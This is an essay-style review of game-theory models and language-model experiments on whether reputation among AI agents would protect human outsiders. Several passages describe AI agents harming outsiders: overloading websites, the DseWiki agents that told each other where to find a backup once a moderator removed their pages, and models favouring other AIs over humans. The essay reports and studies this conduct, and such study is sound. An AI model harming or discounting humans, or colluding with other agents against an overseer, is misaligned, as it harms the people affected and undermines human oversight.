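Agents that seldom meet the same partner twice can't rely on threatening to stop trading with each other, but they can still rely on reputation. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have a good reputation so that they keep their own and are helped in turn. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as depending on a group's collective memory, rather than on one individual's memory of another as direct reciprocity does.

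In the usual model, one agent (the donor) can give up an amount c of its own payoff to give another (the recipient) a larger benefit b. Everyone else watches and rates the donor good or bad. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) divides a norm into an action rule, which specifies whom donors should help, and an assessment rule, which determines the donor's new reputation. The simplest assessment rules depend only on what the donor did. Others also depend on the recipient's reputation, and the most elaborate depend on both of these and the donor's earlier reputation.

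Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, now called the "leading eight", that lead to almost full cooperation when mistakes are rare and that no small group of agents can profitably abandon. All eight have four features:

1. A good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
2. A donor that refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad.
3. A good donor may refuse to help a bad recipient and still stay good.
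4. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

The leading eight rules differ on questions such as whether a good donor should lose its reputation for helping a bad recipient. These details can matter a great deal. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of 100 in which the benefit of help was five times its cost. The table compares four rules, all of which rate helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Two of the four, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, belong to the leading eight.

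| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Glynatsi and colleagues prove exactly when a norm is stable. A donor does best to help if

[R(C) − R(D)] × Δv > c

Here R(C) and R(D) are the donor's chances of a good reputation after helping and after refusing, and Δv is how much more the donor will earn in the long run with a good reputation than with a bad one. If the inequality is reversed, the donor does best to refuse. A population in which nobody helps is also stable, because a good reputation is then worth nothing.

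Everyone in these models is an insider with a reputation, so the leading eight norms don't determine how agents treat outsiders. That depends on whether an agent's peers class outsiders as good or bad. If they class a website's owner as good, an agent that refuses the owner consideration damages its own reputation. If they class the owner as bad, all eight norms let a good agent refuse and stay good, and under four of them, including Stern Judging, a good agent would lose its good reputation by helping. In either case, the insiders could cooperate almost perfectly with one another.

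### What a lost reputation is worth

The same reasoning applies when an agent gains by doing harm, with the gain taking the place of the cost it saves by refusing to help. Let g be the gain from harming an outsider, v the value per round of good standing, δ the weight an agent gives the next round compared with this one, and q the chance that peers notice the harm and hold it against the agent. Standing that is lost forever costs v in every later round, which comes to vδ + vδ² + vδ³ and so on, or vδ/(1 − δ). The agent therefore forgoes the gain if

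q · v · δ/(1 − δ) > g

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, good standing is worth 9, as in the trading example. If g = 5, q must exceed 5/9, or about 0.56, to deter the agent. A more patient agent is easier to deter: at δ = 0.99, standing is worth 99, and a 6% chance of losing it is enough. At δ = 0.8, standing is worth only 4, which is less than g, so the agent will harm the outsider even if its peers are certain to find out and condemn it.

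The outsider's loss does not appear in this inequality either, so its size matters only if peers judge greater harm more harshly.

The formula also assumes that a bad reputation lasts forever, whereas the leading eight let an agent repair it. If peers in the example always noticed the harm but forgave it after seven rounds, the agent would lose about 4.7 and gain 5. Peers would have to stay away for at least eight rounds to leave the agent worse off. Glynatsi and colleagues find that under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit b, because a donor's next act replaces its old reputation. An agent would then come out ahead if it gained more than b from harming an outsider. Forgiveness therefore reduces what an agent loses by harming outsiders, even though it also helps insiders recover from mistakes.

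Some agents don't last long enough to lose much standing. Those on DseWiki were gone within about an hour, so their peers could not avoid an agent for what it had done the day before. Reputation might instead attach to a model or to the company that runs it. A company outlasts its agents, but its reputation deters harm only if the company loses business over the harm and then changes how its agents behave.

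### Two stable ways to treat harm to outsiders

An agent can estimate v and δ from its own prospects, but not q, which depends on what other agents will do. Suppose peers notice 80% of harmful acts, and an agent loses business in proportion to the share of peers that avoid it. With the earlier numbers, refraining from harm is worthwhile for the agent only if more than about 69% of the peers that notice the harm would avoid it afterward. If peers noticed less than 56% of harmful acts, refraining wouldn't be worthwhile even if every peer that noticed avoided the agent.

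Peers in a market need a reason to refuse to deal with an offender, because refusing means giving up a profitable deal, whereas refusing to help in the donation game saves money. Their own standing can be that reason if they follow something like Stern Judging, so that anyone who deals with a bad agent becomes bad too. If a deal with the offender is worth 1, and taking it carries an 80% chance of losing standing worth 9, the expected loss is 7.2. The agent does better to refuse, even if it doesn't care about the outsider.

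Now suppose the same agents do not count harm to outsiders, so an agent that harms one stays in good standing. Another agent that refuses to deal with it gives up 1 and also commits an offense, because the rule forbids refusing a partner in good standing. If no other agent refuses, the one that does faces the same expected loss of 7.2 that protected the outsider in the first case.

So a norm that counts harm to outsiders against an agent and a norm that ignores it can both be stable, even with the same agents, payoffs and general rule for judging. This undercuts the strongest forms of the first two views, because Hanson and Assadi can't infer from AIs' need for reputations that those reputations will cover the treatment of humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't infer the opposite from human weakness. Early examples may matter a lot, since *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found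 that language model agents tend to copy the conduct they have watched. It also found that stronger models give more weight to an individual's own record than to its group label.

### Harm as evidence of character

Peers might avoid an agent that harms outsiders out of self-interest, because it could harm them next. People often judge a dinner companion by how he treats the waiter for the same reason. If this reasoning holds among AIs, peers have a reason to avoid such an agent even without a convention that requires it.

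Suppose 80% of agents are trustworthy partners and 20% are cheats. Dealing with a trustworthy partner earns 1, and dealing with a cheat loses 2, so dealing with an unknown agent earns 0.4 on average. Given the chance, trustworthy agents harm outsiders 10% of the time and cheats 60% of the time, so of every 100 agents, 8 trustworthy ones and 12 cheats will harm an outsider. An agent that has harmed an outsider is therefore 60% likely to be a cheat. Dealing with it loses 0.8 on average, so its peers do best to avoid it.

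Now suppose trustworthy agents harm outsiders as often as cheats do, 60% of the time. An agent that harms an outsider is still 20% likely to be a cheat, so its peers go on dealing with it. For the same reason, in the comparison on If Anyone Builds It, neighbors learn nothing about a man's honesty when he takes a hen's eggs, because honest people take eggs too.

Even if agents judge one another's character, therefore, either treating outsiders well or harming them could remain the convention. When harming outsiders is rare and disreputable, mostly unreliable agents do it, so it is good evidence of unreliability. It becomes poor evidence once it is normal, which helps to keep it normal. A society of AIs that began by treating humans well would have some protection against a change, but there would be little pressure to improve in one that began by treating them badly.

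Training could also link an agent's conduct toward humans with its conduct toward other AIs, much as OpenAI's training for truthfulness and fairness also improved results on other alignment tests. If good conduct toward both comes from the same training, a failure in one is a warning about the other. But a developer could break this link by training an agent to keep its bargains with other agents and ignore everyone else.

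How an agent has treated outsiders is much less useful as evidence if peers can inspect one another directly. Suppose an inspection classifies both honest agents and cheats correctly 95% of the time. In the first example, an agent that has harmed an outsider but passes the inspection is only about 7% likely to be a cheat, which makes it a safer partner than a stranger that nobody has inspected. Peers would deal with offenders that pass as long as the inspection was right a little over 75% of the time. In this example, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore doesn't require AIs to read one another's minds perfectly. But if cheats learned to pass the inspection, a clean record would become valuable evidence again.

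### Norms that benefit someone else

The sociologist James Coleman distinguished conjoint norms, which benefit the people they bind, from disjoint norms, which bind one group for the benefit of another. A rule among traders against fraud is conjoint, since each trader gives up the chance to cheat and gains protection from being cheated. "Children should be seen and not heard" is disjoint, because it binds children for the comfort of adults. A norm against AI agents overloading people's websites would also be disjoint if the agents had no websites of their own.

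The distinction matters because of how Coleman thought norms emerge. *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms* (Opp, 2018) explains that, in Coleman's theory, an externality makes the people it affects want a norm, but whether they get one depends on whether they can reward or punish those responsible. Close ties among the victims help by making it easier to share the work of punishing. Time and money for protests, lawyers or publicity also help. Coleman illustrated the difficulty with Aesop's fable in which the mice agree that somebody should hang a bell on the cat, but none of them will do it.

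Website owners have some of these resources. They can block a crawler, complain to the company behind it or sue. They usually can't lower its standing with other crawlers, because they aren't among the agents whose opinions determine it. Opp argues that networks work better when they include the people the norm is meant to bind. He also suggests that victims want a norm only once the harm passes some threshold. A crawler that slightly slowed thousands of sites might therefore do a lot of damage in total without any one owner thinking it worth acting against.

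If AIs fear being next in line, as Assadi argues they will, this disjoint norm would become a conjoint one, because the AIs that respected human property would expect to need the same protection later. Uncertainty about who is an insider could have a similar effect. A person who looks powerless might own a company that buys from the agent's peers, or might have an AI assistant that reports what happened.

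This uncertainty gives outsiders only limited protection, however. Suppose 10% of apparent outsiders have such backing, and an agent that harms one of them is certain to lose standing worth 9. The expected loss from harming a random apparent outsider is then 0.9, which deters an agent from taking something worth 0.5 but not something worth 5. The protection would be weaker still if agents could easily tell humans from AIs.

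q is also smaller when victims can't report harm. An insider that is cheated can tell its peers, who may well be the cheater's future partners. The DseWiki moderator had no comparable way to warn one batch of agents about another. The agent that told others where to find a backup was warning them about an obstacle, not about harm to the moderator.

Glynatsi and colleagues' results show how much this matters. If an observer mistakes a refusal to help for help with probability ε, and nobody makes any other mistake, Simple Standing and Stern Judging are stable only when

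b/c > 1/(1 − ε)

If observers miss 10% of refusals, the benefit of help, b, has to be about 1.1 times what the helper gives up, c. If they miss 80%, b has to be five times c. Suppose c is instead the gain from harming an outsider, and observers miss 80% of harms because victims can rarely make themselves heard. An agent would then resist only gains smaller than a fifth of b. Offenders would also have reason to hide what they did.

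Even when peers learn of the harm, they may disagree about it. The leading eight norms do worst when agents rely on their own imperfect observations. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, a population can then split into subgroups that cooperate little or not at all with each other. In Pires and colleagues' simulations, a norm close to Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same information and almost none when each agent kept its own private ratings. The paper on quantitative assessment proposes finer grades of reputation than good and bad, but a shared public record of harmful acts might do more for outsiders, provided that victims could add to it and agents had a reason to read it.

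### How language models judge

Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models to rate people in 43,200 short scenarios. In each one, a person either gave another person help, such as money or food, or refused it. The prompt included the model's earlier opinion of the person in need, either good or bad. The researchers varied the names to suggest different genders and cultural backgrounds, then worked out which assessment rule each model was following.

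Every model except Llama 2 7B generally rated helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. The models disagreed about how to rate helping or refusing people with bad reputations. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to Image Score, under which only the act matters. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to Stern Judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Image Score with Shunning, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients. In most model families, larger and newer versions moved from Image Score toward Simple Standing, so their ratings depended more on who was asking for help.

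Simple Standing is better for insiders than Image Score, since it produced more cooperation when reputations were public, but it could be worse for outsiders. An agent that follows Image Score condemns any refusal to help, whoever the victim is, so an outsider needs no reputation to benefit. An agent that follows Simple Standing excuses the refusal if the victim is bad. The more a rule depends on the victim's reputation, the more an outsider's protection depends on how agents classify outsiders.

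The study doesn't show how models would classify outsiders. In every scenario one person helped or refused to help another, and none had an AI agent profit by harming someone outside its group. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and their ratings sometimes varied with the names and, even more, with the setting. The nearly universal disapproval of refusing to help a good person is still mildly encouraging, because a model that regards ordinary humans as good people would presumably think less of an agent that hurt them. The experiments don't show whether it would then turn down a profitable deal with that agent, because the models gave up nothing by rating someone badly.

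Instructions changed the ratings too. When Pires and colleagues told models that their ratings could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, all the models tested moved toward Image Score. Asking models to imagine themselves in the donor's place had less predictable effects. Phi-4 became more forgiving, while Llama 3.1 8B moved toward Shunning. A company could therefore shift q somewhat through its agents' instructions, as we would expect if training and institutions decide the outcome. But with the earlier numbers, harming outsiders becomes unprofitable only if about 69% of the peers that notice a harmful act respond to it, so a company that ran only a tenth of the agents in a market could not bring this about alone.

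## Whether cooperation inside a group comes at others' expense

A reputation system can keep insiders cooperating whether or not it protects outsiders. But in some models of human evolution, cooperation within a group and mistreatment of other groups develop together. If the same were true of AIs, humans would have more to fear as AIs cooperated better with one another.

In-group favoritism means treating members of one's own group better than others in the same situation. An agent can show it mildly, by not helping other groups, or severely, by harming them. Compared with a world without AI agents, a website's owner is no worse off if agents never help, but is worse off if they overload the site.

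Four models explain how favoritism could arise. In all of them, members of other groups also have offspring or get copied, so they aren't full outsiders in the way humans might be to AI agents.

### Helping those who look alike

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the best-known of these models in 2006. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid, and each has one of four visible tags, like colors, that have no meaning of their own. Each agent starts every round with a 12% chance of having offspring, then decides whether to help each of its four nearest neighbors. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbor's by 3. Offspring settle on a free square next to their parent and usually inherit its tag and behavior.

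Each agent has a tag and helps everyone, no one, only agents with its own tag, or only agents with other tags. After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of agents help only those with their own tag. When two of these agents share a tag and are neighbors, each gains 3 points from being helped and loses 1 by helping, for a net gain of 2. When one of them is next to an agent that has a different tag and helps everyone, it gains 3 points and gives no help, while its neighbor loses 1. Agents that help only their own tag therefore tend to spread where they meet agents with a different tag that help everyone.

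Tags alone do not produce this result. If agents meet four random partners a round instead of their neighbors, 86% end up helping no one, and only 10% help just their own kind. If they meet their neighbors but have no tags, about 80% end up helping everyone they meet. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* also found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. This counts against Hammond and Axelrod's argument that favoritism is what lets the agents sustain cooperation.

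The most important factor in the model is that offspring stay close to their parents, so neighbors are usually relatives. A neighbor with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time. If some agents can recognize relatives directly, those that help only relatives make up 76% of the population, and those that rely on tags fall to 16%. The model is therefore mostly an example of kin selection, which Hendrycks expected to favor cooperation among copies of the same AI.

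AI agents could easily have tags, such as a developer's name or a recognizable writing style. The other condition, that agents deal mostly with their own relatives, would hold inside a company that runs many copies of one model, but not in an open market where each agent deals with strangers. The process also need not take many generations. *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) models a version that works by cultural change within a single generation.

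In Hammond and Axelrod's model, members of other groups get no help, but nobody can attack them. They can still lose their place on the grid, because space is limited and agents that take help without returning it have more offspring.

### Altruism and war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a model in which groups kill one another. The model has 20 groups of 26 people, with numbers chosen to resemble the conditions of early human foragers. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either hostile to other groups or tolerant of them.

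An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so the altruist ends up worse off. Hostility is also a disadvantage to the individual when two groups meet peacefully. Each tolerant person then gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026 in total, and hostile people gain nothing.

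Only people who are both altruistic and hostile will fight, because the rest either aren't hostile to the other group or won't risk their lives for their own group. Meetings turn hostile more often when either group has many hostile members, and a hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one side has a larger share of fighters than the other. If fighters make up 80% of one group and 50% of the other, a hostile meeting leads to war 30% of the time. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, 75% of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring replace them.

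Altruism and hostility toward outsiders each die out without the other. Tolerant altruists give to their group but don't fight for it, and hostile people who aren't altruists lose the gains from trade without winning any wars. When the traits occur together, hostility leads to wars, altruists win them, and victory spreads both traits, even though an individual fighter would expect more surviving offspring by becoming tolerant or selfish.

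The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are fighters | 4% | about 67% |
| Share of meetings between groups that are hostile | 24% | about 75% |

In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. Chance events occasionally move the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

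For this to happen among AIs, groups of agents would have to be able to destroy one another and take what the losers had. A company's agents might do something similar if they sabotaged a rival's agents and won its customers. But in the model, fighters are rarer when groups are larger or people move between them more often. AI populations can be very large, and many companies run copies of the same few models, so the conditions for the warlike state may be hard to meet.

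The peaceful state is less reassuring for humans, because tolerance spreads only through the gains from dealing with other groups. Tolerant agents would do no better than hostile ones if the other group had nothing to offer. Wars also start more easily between unequal groups. AIs would therefore have less reason to tolerate humans who had little to sell, and war would start more easily if those humans also had few means of defending themselves. However, AIs would gain from attacking them only if they could use what the humans held.

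Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they showed only that a disposition to war could have evolved in this way, not that humans inherit one. They add that teaching and other experience can redirect or override people's hostility to other groups. Training could probably do the same for AIs.

### Separate records of reputation

Agents can favor their own group without noticing who belongs to it. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models a large population whose groups each keep their own record of everyone's reputation. Every agent helps anyone rated good in its own group's record, and all groups judge by the same rule. The only source of error is that a group's record-keeper occasionally enters the wrong rating.

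Suppose group 1's record wrongly lists an agent as bad, while group 2's correctly lists it as good. A member of group 1 refuses to help this agent. Group 1 considers the refusal justified and keeps the member listed as good. Group 2 considers it a refusal to help a good agent and lists the member as bad. Group 2's agents will then refuse to help that member, which can lead to further disagreements.

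How far this goes depends on the judging rule. The table assumes that record-keepers make mistakes 1% of the time and that 60% of meetings are between members of the same group.

| Rule | How often agents help their own group | How often agents help other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 99% | 97% |
| Stern Judging | 99% | 50% |

Stern Judging does worse because, under it, helping a bad agent also counts as bad. When there are two groups, a member of one is good in the other's record only if the two records agreed about the last agent that member helped or refused to help. Mistakes are as likely to turn agreement into disagreement as disagreement into agreement, so in the long run the records agree only half the time.

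Favoritism can be even stronger if agents do treat groups differently. Nakamura and Masuda describe an earlier model by Masuda in which it could be stable for agents to help every member of their own group and nobody else.

Competition between groups doesn't reliably remove Stern Judging, the harsher rule, either. When the recipient of help gains only twice what the giver loses, groups that use Stern Judging earn more than those that use Simple Standing. When the recipient gains six times what the giver loses, either rule can last once most groups use it.

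Separate records are probably the condition from the four models most likely to hold among AI agents. A company's agents can share logs that other companies' agents cannot read, and the company may have commercial reasons to keep those logs private. But Pires and colleagues found newer language models moving toward Simple Standing, under which the bias is small.

Members of other groups are again refused help rather than attacked. But humans might find it harder than AIs to recover from a mistaken bad rating. In the model, an agent gets a new rating each time it has a chance to help someone. If AI agents never needed a person's help, that person would never get a new rating, and the bad one would stay.

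### Copying within the group

*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) models prejudice as the degree to which an agent discounts the reputations of everyone outside its group. An agent with a prejudice of 0.5 gives an outsider's reputation only half its full weight. A group consists of agents that share a fixed trait and the same level of prejudice.

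Agents come to help those whose reputation is at least as good as their own. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 3 meets a member of another group with a reputation of 4. It would help if it were unprejudiced, but with a prejudice of 0.5 it counts the 4 as a 2 and refuses. Its own group accepts this as a good reason, so its reputation there stays the same, and it keeps what it would have given up by helping. It loses reputation only among the wider population, which matters little if it rarely deals with other groups.

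The simulations had 100 agents, which played 5,000 games in each generation. After each generation, about a tenth of the agents copied another agent's conduct, and successful agents were more likely to be copied. All agents started without prejudice, and mutations introduced it. When the agents' choices of whom to deal with and whom to copy could also evolve, prejudice became established within 10,000 generations, and agents came to deal mostly with their own group and to copy mostly from it. Cooperation rose at the same time, but within groups.

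Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents dealt with their own group and how often they copied from it. They found that agents could cooperate in about 70% of games with very different levels of prejudice:

| Dealings within the group | Copying from within the group | Average prejudice (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

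A high level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how a population treats those outside each group. Frequent dealings with other groups kept prejudice low, because agents depended on the good opinion of the whole population. Copying from the whole population also reduced it. Removing prejudice was harder than preventing it. When all agents began fully prejudiced, dividing them into more sub-populations helped, but only if about 90% of their dealings were with other groups.

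Prejudice was worse when the sub-populations were unequal in size. When one had 90% of the agents and the other 10%, prejudice spread quickly in the smaller one because agents there were more likely to copy a successful prejudiced agent. It then spread to the larger one through agents that copied from the whole population.

The agents in this model are very simple, and Whitaker and colleagues warn that autonomous machines could develop prejudice in the same way. Local copying is plausible among AI agents, since a company can train new agents on its earlier agents' records but usually not on a competitor's. Companies could reduce the risk by making their agents deal with and learn from many other agents.

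These remedies might do less for humans than for other companies' AIs. In the model, dealing with other groups restrains prejudice because agents need those groups' help. If AIs stopped needing anything from humans, they could discount humans' reputations without losing much, even if they dealt with humans often. Even then, the model predicts only that AIs would refuse to help humans, since it includes no way for agents to gain by doing harm.

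### What people do when harm is optional

Experiments with people can test whether loyalty to a group brings hostility to others. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many such experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) and found that, on average, people cooperated more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If the amounts people give follow a normal distribution, someone paired with a member of their own group would give more than someone paired with a member of another group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

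People may favor their own group because they care more about its welfare, or because they expect its members to treat them better (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015, *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*). The dictator game largely separates these two reasons. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept, so there is no point in giving more in the hope of a favor. In the experiments that Balliet and colleagues reviewed, favoritism was weaker in games of this sort (d = 0.19) than in those where each player's result depended on what the other did (d = 0.42). Expectations therefore seem to account for much of the favoritism. This puts people who cannot return favors at a disadvantage, but it doesn't suggest that anyone wants to hurt them.

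In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv directly tested whether people want to hurt another group. They adapted a game between two groups of three players. In the original version, a player can give up 2 units so that each member of their own group, including the player, gains 1. The player loses 1 unit overall. Each contribution also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group. A player might therefore contribute out of loyalty to their own group, hostility to the other, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the contribution alone.

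Halevy and colleagues added a second pool that helped the player's own group just as much but took nothing from the other group. Players who wanted to hurt the other group, or just to finish ahead of it, could still do so at no extra cost, but almost all contributions went to the harmless pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to their own group but did no more harm to the other.

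Groups formed in a laboratory have no history of conflict, so people might behave differently toward real rivals. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) used the same game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Most were still reluctant to actively harm the other group, except when they objected to it on moral grounds. Greater enmity made people less willing to help the other group but not more willing to hurt it.

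These results suggest that giving AI agents a harmless way to get what they need could protect outsiders. In the original game, harming the other group is the only way to help one's own, so even players with no hostility may do it. A team of data-collecting agents might likewise overload a website because that is the only way to get the data it needs. If the site's owner offered a file with all the data, the agents could take that instead, as long as it was as good for them as collecting the data themselves.

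People who generally care about others' results as well as their own tend to favor their own group only when this doesn't hurt another group, while people who care mainly about their own results favor it even when it does.

### Lying together for profit

Halevy and colleagues' players earned nothing extra by hurting the other group. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) studied pairs who could profit at someone else's expense. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the reports matched, each player received that number of euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

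Honest players would match one time in six and earn an average of about €0.58 each per round, while players who always reported two sixes would earn €6 each. Nobody could check individual rolls, but pairs reported matches about 80% of the time, so lying was widespread. People who rolled and reported both dice alone reported matches about 55% of the time, so working with a partner made lying more common. Pairs lied less when only one of the two players stood to gain.

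The money came from the researchers, whose objections could not change what any pair earned. This made them outsiders in the same sense as the website's owner in the careful–careless game. The pairs had no reason to dislike the researchers and harmed them only because it paid. Each player relied on the other to make the lie work, so the willingness to cooperate that helps a team do honest work also made the fraud more profitable.

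The researchers' loss was small, and people might have been more honest if they had been taking money from someone poor. But the experiment shows how agents that are generous to one another could harm humans without being hostile to anyone.

Favoritism requires something that separates one group from another and some advantage in treating them differently. Tags, private records and local copying can all separate groups, and AI agents could easily have all three. Agents need a further reason to harm outsiders, such as the land that winning groups take over in Choi and Bowles's model or the money in the dice game. Without such a reason, AIs that cooperate closely would most likely neglect humans. The danger to humans would then depend on how much they had come to rely on AIs' help.

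## Whether AI models favour other AIs over humans

The simulations of group conflict used very simple agents, and the experiments on loyalty and lying used people. Researchers can also test language models directly, by putting them in groups and recording whom they reward, believe and protect. Few of these experiments include humans, or characters that the models take for humans, so most give only indirect evidence about how AI agents would treat people.

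### Groups that mean nothing

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided people into arbitrary groups, asked them to allocate rewards to others, and found that they tended to favor their own group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a version of this experiment with 64 AI agents in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, ranging from strongly favoring one to strongly favoring the other. Agents mostly chose something near the middle when both recipients belonged to the same group, but shifted toward the member of their own group when the recipients came from different groups. They did so with three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

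The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The favoritism disappeared, and agents divided points between the groups much as they did within them. It returned when agents were unsure whether the others were human. Wang and colleagues think models absorb favoritism from human writing and separately learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with a human.

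The researchers created this doubt on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise in ordinary use. But agents that work online often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a program. An agent whose page vanished from DseWiki, for example, might not have known which had deleted it. If the explanation is right, people would be least protected where agents know them only as account names.

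### When generosity costs something

The agents in this experiment kept none of the points, so they gave up nothing by showing favoritism. Chen tested whether this matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In one version of the task, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In the second version, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus those it gave the other.

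In the costless version, a group name was enough to produce strong favoritism in twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models, even when the agents had no shared history. Median favoritism was about 6 points (a split of 8 to 2), compared with about 2 points in the costly version. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side more than half the time in the costless version. This fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, and to zero when Chen added the option to keep points.

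Part of the drop from 6 points to 2 is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps six points has only four left to give and can't show more than 4 points of favoritism. In the test of different prompts, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points when it could and showed favoritism of about 2.6, so it split the other six roughly 4.3 to 1.7. The share of its giving that went to its own group therefore fell only from about 81% to about 72%. A bare label has less influence when an agent can keep points for itself, but the drop in points exaggerates the difference.

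### Copying what others do

Chen's agents also played ten rounds in which each divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and each could read a log of what it had given and received. This history raised favoritism in the costly task by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds until it reached a ceiling. It also extended to strangers who carried a group's label but had never played. (Some of this increase is arithmetic too, since most models kept fewer points once they had a history and so had more to give.)

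To find out what the agents were learning, Chen replaced the real log with invented ones. In one, each group favored itself; in another, everyone split points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. The table shows how many more points agents then gave their own group than the other group. Negative numbers mean they favored the other group.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other |
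|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

In every model tested, favoritism was close to zero after an even-handed history and reversed after a history of favoring the other group. Neither arithmetic nor attachment to one's own group can explain a reversal. Chen also argues that the reversal counts against the idea that models just repeat the results of famous experiments, because the textbook result is that people favor their own group.

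In ordinary runs, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly between the groups in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly. But Astra favored its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group had favored itself, which a test using only ordinary runs would have missed. When Chen showed it only the choices attributed to it in that history, it favored its group by just 0.2 points. When it saw only the others' choices, it favored its group by 5.0 points. Astra apparently stayed fair in the ordinary runs because every agent began with an even split and then saw the others do the same.

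Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It copied its group's generosity toward the other side but hardly copied favoritism toward its own side. Anthropic's training probably makes this model resist examples of favoritism but not examples of generosity. This would help outsiders if it also held when they were human, which Chen did not test.

Chen tested whether agents give more weight to an individual's record or to its group label. Agents received a history in which each group favored itself, but one member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to it and one member of the other group had always been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the generous outsider by 1.3 to 8.9 points, while the four smallest still favored the stingy member of their own group. People who deal with an agent often and treat it well might therefore do better than a label such as "human" would suggest.

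People who rarely deal with agents may not get this benefit. In 11 of the 15 models, agents that could give points to an established member of their group or to a newcomer gave about 9 to the established member and 1 to the newcomer, who had done nothing wrong but had no record.

Agents also took cues from their group about whom to blame. When one member of the group was caught cheating, agents running 14 of the 15 models almost always gave up a point to disavow it publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share that did so fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. In those models, whether an agent loses standing for a wrong depends heavily on how its peers have already reacted. This fits the earlier calculation in which condemning harm to outsiders and ignoring it were both stable.

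The size of these effects depends on wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed it under all four wordings. Chen's groups all consisted of AI agents, and Wang and colleagues found that the word "human" changes how agents treat another group. An agent might therefore copy unfairness to people less readily than unfairness to a group called Gold.

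### Whom models believe

Favoritism can affect whose answers an agent accepts, as well as how it shares points. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a conformity test like that of Zhu and colleagues on 12 open-weight models. Seven participants all gave the same wrong answer, but the researchers varied who the participants were. Models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels. When the prompt distinguished AIs from humans, the rate was 17.4% with seven AIs and 11.8% with seven humans. The rate with humans was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

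So the models gave extra weight to AIs but did not clearly discount humans. They discounted other outsiders much more. When the researchers assigned a model to a group called Blue and the seven wrong answers came from a group called Green, the model followed those answers only 4.2% of the time. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may keep them from discounting human opinions in this way. They also suggest that models may already assume unlabeled participants are human, so labeling them as human changes little.

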